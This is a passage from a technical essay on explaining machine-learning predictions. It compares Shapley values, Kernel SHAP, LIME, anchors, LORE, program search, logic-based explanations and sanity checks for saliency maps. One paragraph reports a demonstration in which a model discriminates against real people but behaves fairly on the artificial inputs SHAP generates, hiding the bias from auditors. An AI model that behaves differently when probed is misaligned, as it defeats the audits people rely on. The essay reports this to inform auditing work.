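In the alarm example, which uses zeros in place of the average, this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0. Integrated Gradients has the same property relative to its baseline.

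Shapley's theorem is the main argument for the method. Shapley proved that his division of credit is the only one that adds up in this way, gives equal credit to players who contribute equally, gives none to a player who never contributes, and is additive, meaning that a player's credit in two games combined is the sum of the player's credits in each.

The cost is that the formula needs *v*(*S*) for every subset, and there are 2*ᵈ* of them. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. Decision trees allow a much faster calculation, but for other models people usually rely on approximations. The most general of these is Kernel SHAP. It samples some of the subsets and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but a subset of *k* features gets the weight

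(*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*) ]

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and all the subsets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model at both. For the alarm, the surrogate is 0.5*z₁* + 0.5*z₂*, which is right at (1, 1) and (0, 0) but predicts 0.5 when one sign is on, where the true output is 1.

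With two features, SHAP's slopes are the same as those of the equally weighted fit, but with three they differ. For min(1, *x₁* + *x₂* + *x₃*) at (1, 1, 1), the equally weighted fit gives each sign 0.25, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned, whereas SHAP gives each sign a third. Covert and colleagues showed that occlusion also fits this scheme, with weight only on the full input and the copies missing one feature. Much of the difference between occlusion, LIME and SHAP therefore comes from how they weight the altered copies.

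LIME and Kernel SHAP both use random samples, so running either one twice gives slightly different answers. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise by repeatedly explaining a random forest's predictions of whether 120 people in US census data had high incomes. LIME's answers were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP's, but the comparison was uneven because Kernel SHAP ran the forest on about 60,000 altered inputs per explanation and LIME on 5,000.

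Patel also rounded people's ages to the middle of a few broad bands before passing them to the forest. In four of the six versions tested, rounding changed LIME's coefficient for age no more than rerunning LIME did. Without the repeated runs, this noise would have looked like an effect of rounding. In all six versions, rounding changed Kernel SHAP's values for age by more than its run-to-run noise, but it hardly changed the order of the features.

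Patel had to override default settings in both programs. By default, LIME splits each numerical feature into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the data, so the explanation is about whether someone's age falls in a certain range, not the effect of being slightly older. SHAP's software can, by default, set small values to exactly zero. Users who accept the defaults may never learn that the software grouped their data or zeroed those values.

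### What takes the place of a missing feature?

There are two main ways to fill in the features that *v*(*S*) treats as unknown. **Independent filling** keeps the known values and draws the others at random from the data, whether or not they fit the known ones. **Conditional filling** draws only values that are likely given the known ones. The two methods agree when the features are independent but generally differ when they are not. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but Kernel SHAP uses independent filling as a shortcut.

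The scores can depend on how the missing inputs are filled in. Suppose an alarm outputs *x₁* and ignores *x₂*, but in the data both signs are on in half the cases and off in the rest. When both are on, the output is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the two scores must add up to 0.5. Independent filling gives all of it to *x₁*, while conditional filling gives 0.25 to each sign, because learning that *x₂* is on reveals that *x₁* is on too.

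*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in a linear model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional filling assigned importance to body mass index, which the model did not use but is correlated with features it did use. This would mislead someone who wanted to know how changing body mass index alone would affect the prediction, but it could help an auditor, since a model that leaves out a sensitive feature may still depend on it through correlated features.

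Independent filling never gives credit to an unused feature, but it creates inputs that could not exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature breaks that rule. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but they still affect the explanation. A deceptive model can also use such inputs to hide discrimination. The paper cites a demonstration in which a model discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so its explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

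LIME has the same problem. Patel points out that if a table has a separate column for each occupation, LIME can create records of people with two occupations or none. In photographs, the flat patch of colour that replaces part of the image may itself give the network a clue. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight ways of choosing the fill-in colour on a photograph that a network had classified as a band-aid. None led LIME to rank the band-aid as the most important patch. The three researchers suggest that this kind of failure occurs when the new colour is close to the old one, or when the shape of the patch reveals what it contained.

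When Lindl and colleagues used a generative model to fill the gaps with realistic scenery, the band-aid ranked first. But a realistic fill did not always remove the object. In a photograph of rose hips, thin slivers of the fruit remained around the edge of the patch, and the generative model used them to recreate the rose hips. Lindl and colleagues had to enlarge the patch by 8 pixels to remove the slivers.

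Conditional filling is similarly difficult for tabular data because it needs a good estimate of how every subset of features relates to the rest. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage compared with independent filling. The explanation then depends on a second model, which has its own errors.

### Do Shapley values measure importance?

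Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between the two kinds of filling as a catch-22, and they argue that conditional filling also lets a redundant column change the importance of the others. Suppose the two signs in the original alarm are rare and unrelated, so that the average output is close to 0. At (1, 1), each sign gets about 0.5. If the data also included an exact copy of *x₂*, any one of the three columns would be enough to infer that the output is 1, so each would get about a third. The importance of *x₁* would fall even though the alarm had not changed. If *x₂* were a protected characteristic such as sex, two auditors could reach different figures for the same model because one of them had included a redundant column.

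Some of their other objections apply even when the features are independent. They question additivity, an assumption needed to make the Shapley value the only possible answer. Additivity suits models that add separate effects better than models that multiply them. For example, a model might output *x₁* × *x₂*, where both features average zero. At (10, 0.1) the output is 1, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. This split is reasonable, since the expected output is zero unless both features are known. But the equal values don't show that increasing *x₂* by 1 would raise the output by 10, while increasing *x₁* by 1 would raise it by only 0.1.

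A positive Shapley value also does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues use a score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with *x* = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of *x* is 2. Since 2 is the maximum score, any change to *x*, including an increase, would lower it.

They also argue that few people want to know what Shapley values measure. Someone refused a loan usually wants to know why they were refused when another applicant was accepted. SHAP instead compares the decision with the model's average output, which may not correspond to any real applicant. Even with a better comparison, each value averages the effects of many changes, so it does not show the effect of any single change.

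Chen and colleagues, who included Lundberg and Lee, replied that people should use independent filling to learn how a model behaves and conditional filling to learn about the world from the data. They gave an experiment for each case, both with linear models.

In the first experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by Shapley value and set the top features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the Shapley values were computed with independent filling. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's independent Shapley value is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves from its average to its actual value.

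In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional filling found more of the 40 than independent filling did. But independent filling did about as well when they used it to explain a different linear model, one that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing the conditional filling took six hours.

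Covert, Lundberg and Lee went further in defending conditional filling. They proved that it is the only kind consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. This is a strong argument for using it to measure how much information a feature carries, but it matters less for finding out what would happen if the feature changed. Neither reply deals with the product or the score of 2 − (*x* − 1)², where both kinds of filling give the same answer. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes Shapley residuals, which are a partial remedy. With independent filling, they measure the interactions between features that Shapley values leave out. They would therefore detect the interaction in the product, but they can't help with the score, which has only one feature.

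Later critics compared Shapley values with rules. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero.

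Both can occur in a model with only two on/off features. Suppose the model outputs 1 whenever *x₁* is on. When *x₁* is off, it outputs 0 if *x₂* is on and 4 if *x₂* is off. At (1, 1), *x₁* alone guarantees the output of 1, and changing *x₂* has no effect. But if all four combinations are equally common, the Shapley value of *x₁* is 0 and that of *x₂* is −0.5.

A defender could say that SHAP and the rules measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because early advocates of Shapley values had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero. The defence is mathematically correct, since the average output here is 1.5 and the −0.5 accounts for the difference between that and 1. Also, *x₂* affects the output when *x₁* is off, so Shapley's conditions do not require it to get zero. But the critics are right that people are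 likely to read the list as a guide to what determined this output, and anyone who did would pick the wrong feature.

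## Do rules and short programs say more than a list of features?

A list of weights doesn't show how the features combine. Take the alarm min(1, *x₁* + *x₂*) again, where each warning sign is either on or off. A weight of 0.5 for each sign doesn't show whether one sign is enough to set off the alarm. The linear models that LIME and SHAP fit to it get at least two of the four cases wrong. The program "*x₁* or *x₂*" gets all four right, and a reader can work out its output without arithmetic.

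The gap between a feature list and a program is wider for an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two signs is on. The best linear fit to its four outputs is 0.5 everywhere, so a LIME explanation that weighted all four equally would give both signs a coefficient of zero, even though switching either sign always changes the output. The program "if *x₁* then not *x₂*, otherwise *x₂*" describes this alarm exactly.

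Writing these programs was easy because we already had the formulas. For a trained network, a method has to find a rule by running the network on a sample of inputs, and there may be no short rule that is right for all of them.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, turned to rules in *Anchors* (2018) because users could not tell where a LIME explanation applied. In one example, a network judges whether a review is positive. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader might expect the same in a review that contains "not good", where "not" has the opposite effect. Their alternative is an **anchor**, an if-then rule. When its condition holds, the model nearly always gives the same prediction. The anchor in this example is that if the review contains "not" and "bad", the network predicts "positive".

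More precisely, a rule *A* must be true of the original input *x*, and the model must give the original prediction for at least a fraction *τ* of the altered copies *z* that satisfy the rule:

precision(*A*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *A* ) ≥ *τ*

Ribeiro and colleagues set *τ* to 0.95. Among the rules that meet this threshold, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, the share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule. If all four combinations are equally likely, the rule "*x₁* is on" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5 for the first alarm at (1, 1).

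*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) originally defined coverage as how often people think they can predict a model's output, and precision as how often their predictions are right. A rule connects these original meanings to the later ones, because anyone can check whether a new input satisfies the rule's conditions.

The number of possible rules doubles with each extra feature, so the method can't try them all. It builds them up instead:

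1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a set of candidates, each with one more condition that is true of the original input.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on altered copies that satisfy it. A bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among uncertain options, concentrates the runs on the candidates that are hardest to rank.
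4. Keep the ten best candidates and extend them in the same way.
5. Of the rules that almost certainly reach the required precision, return the one with the greatest coverage.

This took between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. To make the altered copies of a text, the method replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For photographs, it pastes another image over the patches outside the rule. Precision is measured on these copies, which may look nothing like the inputs the model receives in use.

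An explanation that copies a model's behavior can be informative even when it looks strange. One system answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

Rules with high precision often have low coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tabular datasets with three kinds of model. Average precision on new records was between 93.4 and 99.7 per cent, but average coverage was between 1.1 and 28.6 per cent. The lowest coverage was for a neural network that predicted re-arrest. Showing several anchors increases coverage. For a different model of the re-arrest data, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the records. In a small user study, people predicted a model's output more accurately with anchors than with LIME, though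 they attempted fewer predictions.

Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary. When one model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000, his anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve facts in his record, including his race, occupation and country. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be better in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high.

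A correct anchor also gives no information about inputs outside it. "If *x₁* is on, the alarm sounds" is true of an alarm that responds to either sign and of one that ignores *x₂*. The first alarm can still sound when *x₁* is off, though a reader may conclude from the rule that it stays silent. The rule "*x₂* is on" is an equally good anchor for the first alarm, but the method returns only one rule, so the user would not learn that the other sign matters as much.

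### Rules about what would change the prediction

Someone refused a loan needs to know how the model treats inputs the rule doesn't cover. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with LORE, which pairs a rule for the prediction with counterfactual rules that show which changes would reverse it.

LORE makes about 1,000 artificial records close to the original. A genetic algorithm starts with copies of the original, then swaps and mutates their values over ten generations, keeping the most suitable records each time. One run favours nearby records with the same prediction as the original and another favours those with the opposite prediction, so the sample includes both sides of the decision boundary. LORE then fits a decision tree to the model's predictions for these records.

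Suppose the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule: if the applicant is 25 or younger, is a clerk and has an income of at most 900, refuse. LORE then looks for paths that end in approval and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the clerk fails. Two paths remain here, each requiring one change: an income above 900 or a different job.

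The Court of Justice of the European Union has said that information of this kind, about how different personal data would have changed the result, could be a sufficient explanation of an automated credit decision. But LORE's rules describe the tree, and the tree's predictions can differ from the model's. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, re-arrest and credit. The tree and the model agreed on the original record 96 per cent of the time, but only 59 per cent of the time when the researchers changed records according to the counterfactual rules. So the clerk could raise their income above 900 and still be refused. The 59 per cent was the best result from the five ways of generating records that the researchers compared. The others gave between 35 and 50 per cent.

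Unlike anchors, LORE doesn't need someone to divide numerical features into ranges beforehand, because its decision tree chooses the cut-offs. In tests by LORE's developers, its rules were about as precise as anchors and covered more records. Its rules also changed less when the developers explained the same record repeatedly.

Both methods are restricted to conditions on one feature at a time. If the two warning signs vary in strength between 0 and 1, the alarm reaches its maximum whenever *x₁* + *x₂* is at least 1. Single-feature conditions can only approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase of small steps. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, a group that includes LORE's developers, acknowledged in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) that simple rules may not be expressive enough for deep neural networks. They proposed richer rules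 that can combine features, such as refusing credit when two account balances add up to less than 200.

### Searching for a program

A program can express a rule, a tree, a linear model or a mixture of them. Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), in *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, therefore proposed searching for a program directly instead of settling on one of these forms in advance. Like LIME, their method makes a set *Z* of altered copies of the input *x* and runs the model *f* on them. It then looks for the program *p* that minimises

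*L*(*f*, *p*, *Z*, *Πₓ*) + *Ω*(*p*)

The first term measures how badly the program's outputs match the model's, with weights *Πₓ* that make copies similar to *x* count for more. The second penalises complexity. In their prototype, *Ω* was 0 for a program with fewer than eight nodes and infinite otherwise, so programs within the limit were not rewarded for being shorter. A node is a single feature, constant or operator, so "*x₁* or *x₂*" has three and "(*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*)" has seven, the most allowed.

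The language had true and false, *and*, *or* and *not*, numbers, addition, subtraction, multiplication, input features and if-then-else. It had no loops, recursion or variables. Even so, there are far too many programs to check one by one, so Singh and colleagues used simulated annealing. This method repeatedly makes a random change to the current program by growing, shrinking or replacing part of it. Early on, it often accepts changes that make the fit worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck on mediocre programs. It accepts fewer of these changes as the search goes on.

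Singh and colleagues showed programs for one person in the Adult dataset, which concerns income, and one patient in a hospital readmission dataset. In each case they explained a decision tree, a random forest and a logistic regression. Readers can check the decision tree's program against the tree itself. For the person in the Adult data, the program was shorter than the tree's path because it left out education, which made no difference to that prediction. For the patient, the program was right except that it did not account for the possibility that the patient had died.

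Errors like this are hard to rule out, because a program that ignores a condition still fits well if few of the altered copies violate that condition. In the alarm example, if the sample contains (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (0, 0), the program "always sound the alarm" fits perfectly and is shorter than "*x₁* or *x₂*". A reader could easily simulate this program but would wrongly predict an alarm whenever both signs were off.

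The paper was a proposal with a prototype. None of the three models was a neural network, and Singh and colleagues left user studies to future work. Their examples show that short programs can be readable and sometimes accurate, but they are weak evidence that short programs explaining a large network would be too.

In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tried to recover a program from a very small neural network. Their method, RICE, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logic program consistent with a set of examples. The network output a stop or go command for a simulated car, given the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. Its training data came from known rules, with 2 per cent noise. For instance, the car should stop at a red light less than 60 metres away, and at an amber light between 10 and 80 metres away.

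RICE varied the distance one metre at a time and kept the end points and the points where the network's answer changed. This reduced the network's behaviour to twelve examples, which also showed small departures from the intended rules. At an amber light, for instance, the network stopped the car at distances from 9 to 78 metres. But the search program could not handle all the inputs together, so Paçacı and colleagues gave it only the four examples with a red light. The search returned a correct program for red lights, which stops the car below 60 metres and otherwise lets it go.

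Paçacı and colleagues' English translation of the program reversed the two outputs, so in that version the car drives on when close to a red light. The mistake was in the write-up, but it would have misled a user who had only the English version. The search also failed for networks with less than 90 per cent accuracy. They recommend comparing the program with the network on random inputs, which would catch a bad translation and many errors in the program.

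### Explanations with a guarantee

An anchor may fail for up to 5 per cent of the altered copies, and there is no limit on how often it fails elsewhere. **Logic-based explanations** offer a guarantee instead. Such an explanation is a set *S* of features of the input *v* that is enough to fix the prediction, whatever the values of the others:

for every possible input *x*, if *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*)

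The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. The first alarm has two such sets at (1, 1), {*x₁*} and {*x₂*}. One way to find a set is to start with all the features and try dropping each in turn. At each step, an automated reasoning program searches for an input that matches the original input on the remaining features but gets a different prediction. If it proves that none exists, the feature can be dropped.

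In the previous section's criticism of Shapley values, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these minimal sets. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, by Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value even if the model outputs only 0 or 1. One of their models has three on/off features. It outputs *x₂* when *x₁* is on and *x₃* when *x₁* is off. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the first two features guarantee it. The third is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/8.

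*Explainability is Not a Game* has a more striking example. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will do. The prediction for every honours student is 1. Among the others, arts students get 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they don't, and everyone else gets 0. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction. But if all combinations are equally common, the Shapley values are:

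| Feature | Original model | Model with 3 and 2 in place of 7 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies science | −0.5 | −0.22 |

The second column comes from changing only the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme. That moves honours status from last place to first, although no honours student's prediction has changed.

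These cases are not rare among small models. An irrelevant feature can get a non-zero Shapley value in more than 99 per cent of the possible functions of four on/off features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that for any number of on/off features from four upwards, there are models in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value or ties for it. Most functions of four features are very unlike trained models, so the 99 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in practice. However, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* reports the same problem in publicly available classifiers, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that it also occurs in models whose outputs change smoothly.

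Shapley values can be defended here too on the grounds that they answer a different question. *We need to explain our explanations* describes that question as how much the features contribute to an outcome relative to the expected outcome for a chosen reference group. In the college example, learning that a student studies science lowers the expected prediction from 1.42 to 0.5, so a negative value for science makes sense. A logic-based explanation would leave this out. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) similarly distinguish asking why a prediction occurred from asking about the relative importance of features. They call Shapley values misleading unless the irrelevant features, and only those, get a value of zero, but Shapley values were not designed to meet that condition.

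Even so, someone who asks why this student got a 1 sees a zero beside the only feature that mattered. But relevance can also mislead, because a feature counts as relevant even if it matters only for a combination of values that no real input has.

Létoffé and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected output with a value of 1 if a set of features guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. Irrelevant features then always get zero. In the first alarm at (1, 1), each sign still gets 0.5. They compared the new rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, average agreement ranged from 0 for an image network to 0.84 for a decision tree, so their claim of "essentially no correlation" overstates the results.

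### What a guarantee costs

Fast algorithms can find a minimal set for some kinds of model. For others, the problem is computationally hard because the guarantee has to hold for every possible input, and a photograph has too many pixels to check every combination of their values. Reasoning programs can avoid checking inputs one at a time, but they may not finish in a reasonable time on a large network.

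For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the guarantee only on a sample, such as the training data. The guarantee is then much weaker, because it means only that no sampled input has the same values for the chosen features but a different prediction. In a large input space, the check can succeed just because no other sampled input has those values. If no other image in the sample has exactly the same values at three particular pixels, those pixels count as a complete explanation of the prediction, whether or not the network uses them.

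## Do saliency maps depend on what the network learned?

We can check a rule or a short program by comparing its answers with the network's on new inputs. A saliency map makes no such definite predictions, so its errors are harder to detect. But we can easily test a weaker requirement, that the map depends on what the network learned. An untrained network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method produces the same map for it and for the trained network, the map can't explain anything the trained network learned.

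Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. The **parameter randomization test** replaces the network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps for the same image before and after. In the main version, the researchers randomized the top layer, which computes the class scores, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the first layer. They also randomized each layer separately, leaving the others unchanged.

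In the **data randomization test**, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of them. The network could do this only by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If a method draws the same map for this network and for a properly trained one, it is not explaining the relationship between images and labels.

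They ran the first test on Inception v3, a large classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They ran both tests on small convolutional and fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST). To compare two maps, they used rank correlation, which is 1 if the maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the scores. For the photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity. SSIM (the structural similarity index) compares local patterns of brightness, and the HOG measure compares the directions of edges in each part of the map.

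### Which methods passed?

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. Their maps hardly changed as the weights of Inception v3 became random. Shuffling the labels did alter the Guided Backpropagation maps of digits, but the maps still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction. For a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of bones, the Guided Backpropagation map looked the same when every weight was random.

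The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomization, and the visual measures and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking at the maps might therefore not have noticed how much their values had changed.

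Both methods multiply something like a gradient by the input, and this explains most of the result. If you multiply a photograph of a bird by random numbers, pixel by pixel, you get a noisy photograph of a bird. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the gradient with random vectors.

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, made the broader claim that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, objected in *A Note about* that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and that with a black baseline these pixels get a score of zero from any network. Shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two lists of otherwise random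 positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half their entries are zero in the same places.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the unsigned correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as when they multiplied a digit by each of two unrelated random lists. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero. They concluded that Integrated Gradients does depend on the weights, but added that this does not make it trustworthy. I think the remaining disagreement is about presentation. Drawing positive and negative scores in different colours helps, but Adebayo and colleagues found that even then the digit stood out so clearly that an analyst could mistake a map from the shuffled-label network for a legitimate one.

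Another option is to leave out the multiplication. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) did this for an Inception network in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, the SSIM between the original and randomized maps roughly halved. It made little difference for BERT, a language model they had trained to judge sentiment, because randomizing the model changed the explanations completely either way. A language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers with no visible structure, and their positive and negative scores can cancel when added up. The experiments covered only about ten examples of each kind, but they suggest that traces of the input remaining after randomization are largely a problem with images.

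### The resemblance to edge detectors

An edge detector is a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs, and some were strikingly similar. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which did worst on the tests, resembled it most. A reader who sees the outline of a bird next to the prediction "bird" may well accept it as the reason for the prediction, even if the outline came from an edge detector.

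A convolutional network's saliency map can show the edges in an image even if the network is untrained. A simple example is a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over an image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map, even if the filter's weights are random.

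### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for Guided Backpropagation. If a network has a single layer with enough random filters, the method approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) is enough to see why. Each filter has two random weights, *w₁* and *w₂*, and it switches on if

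*w₁* × 1 + *w₂* × 0 > 0

which means that *w₁* is positive. Now average the filters that switch on. Their second weights are as often negative as positive, so they cancel. Their first weights are all positive, and average about 0.8 if the weights come from a standard bell curve. The result is (0.8, 0), a dimmer copy of the patch. The same happens at every patch, and together the copies redraw the image.

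The plain gradient uses the same filters, but it first multiplies each one by the weight that connects it to the class score. Half of those weights are negative, so the copies of the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the copies add up. This makes its pictures sharp but also removes the information about the class.

The proof does not apply exactly to trained networks, because their filters are not random. Nie and colleagues found that in a trained VGG-16, only part of the image is recovered. Early filters respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, leaving a clean drawing of the object. On 10,000 ImageNet images, they found that maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far more with plain gradients than with Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it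 as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

### Why positive relevance forgets the class

Several other methods with their own backward rules fail for a different reason. A popular version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back only positive relevance, so each layer in effect multiplies the relevance by a table of numbers that are never negative. Suppose a network has two units in each layer, and each unit passes two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one-third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, the shares going down are:

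(1, 0) → (0.67, 0.33) → (0.56, 0.44) → … → (0.502, 0.498) after five layers

If it all starts on the second unit, the shares after five layers are (0.498, 0.502). Only the starting point distinguished one class from the other, and by now its effect on the shares has almost disappeared.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that long products of non-negative matrices behave like this under fairly mild conditions. The later layers can then only make the whole map stronger or weaker, and rescaling the map for display removes even that difference. In their tests on VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, affected methods produced nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one, with an SSIM very close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

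The basic LRP rule, which is close to gradient times input, does not have this problem. Neither does DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they are passed back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two in DeepLIFT, the method failed as the theory predicts, which is good evidence that they found the cause.

They also confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues, which had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomized. So the original finding that the maps don't change when any layer is randomized was too strong, and the X-ray comparison may have the same fault. The finding still holds for later layers, since Sixt and Nie both reproduced it with their own code. It is also more damaging there, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

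These maps may still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading them as showing what input information the network used, rather than as scores for how much each pixel mattered. It also cites work in which such maps helped find spurious correlations.

### Do the tests depend on the task?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network would highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method could therefore fail the test because of the images, and built tasks where this could not happen.

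In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete images. In another, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to classify the one from a particular list of five classes. The espresso was on the list, so a correct map should highlight only it. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed both tasks. In the second, their maps highlighted only the espresso, whereas the maps from an untrained network covered both pictures.

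I think this is compatible with Nie and Sixt, although it seems to contradict them. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with ones that were random throughout or had not been trained for the task. The weights of the convolutional layers determine which patches survive in a Guided Backpropagation map, so training those layers to ignore baboons removes the baboon from the map. The map can still be insensitive to the last few layers. Yona and Greenfeld give example pictures and don't measure how often the maps were right, but the examples do show that "Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model" is false as a general statement.

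Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that results also depend on the network. They tested networks that locate objects in photographs, and scored by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and only 1 on Faster R-CNN. It scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has none of the units that replace negative totals with zero, the only places where Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient. The scores come from 15 detections, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

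### How much does randomizing from the top destroy?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the tests conflict with the results of another way of judging maps. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's score fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet images. The score fell further when they blurred regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP than when they blurred those chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the question, but their arguments can be checked independently of that.

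If a network's lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful saliency map should leave the grass blank in both cases, so the two maps will look somewhat alike.

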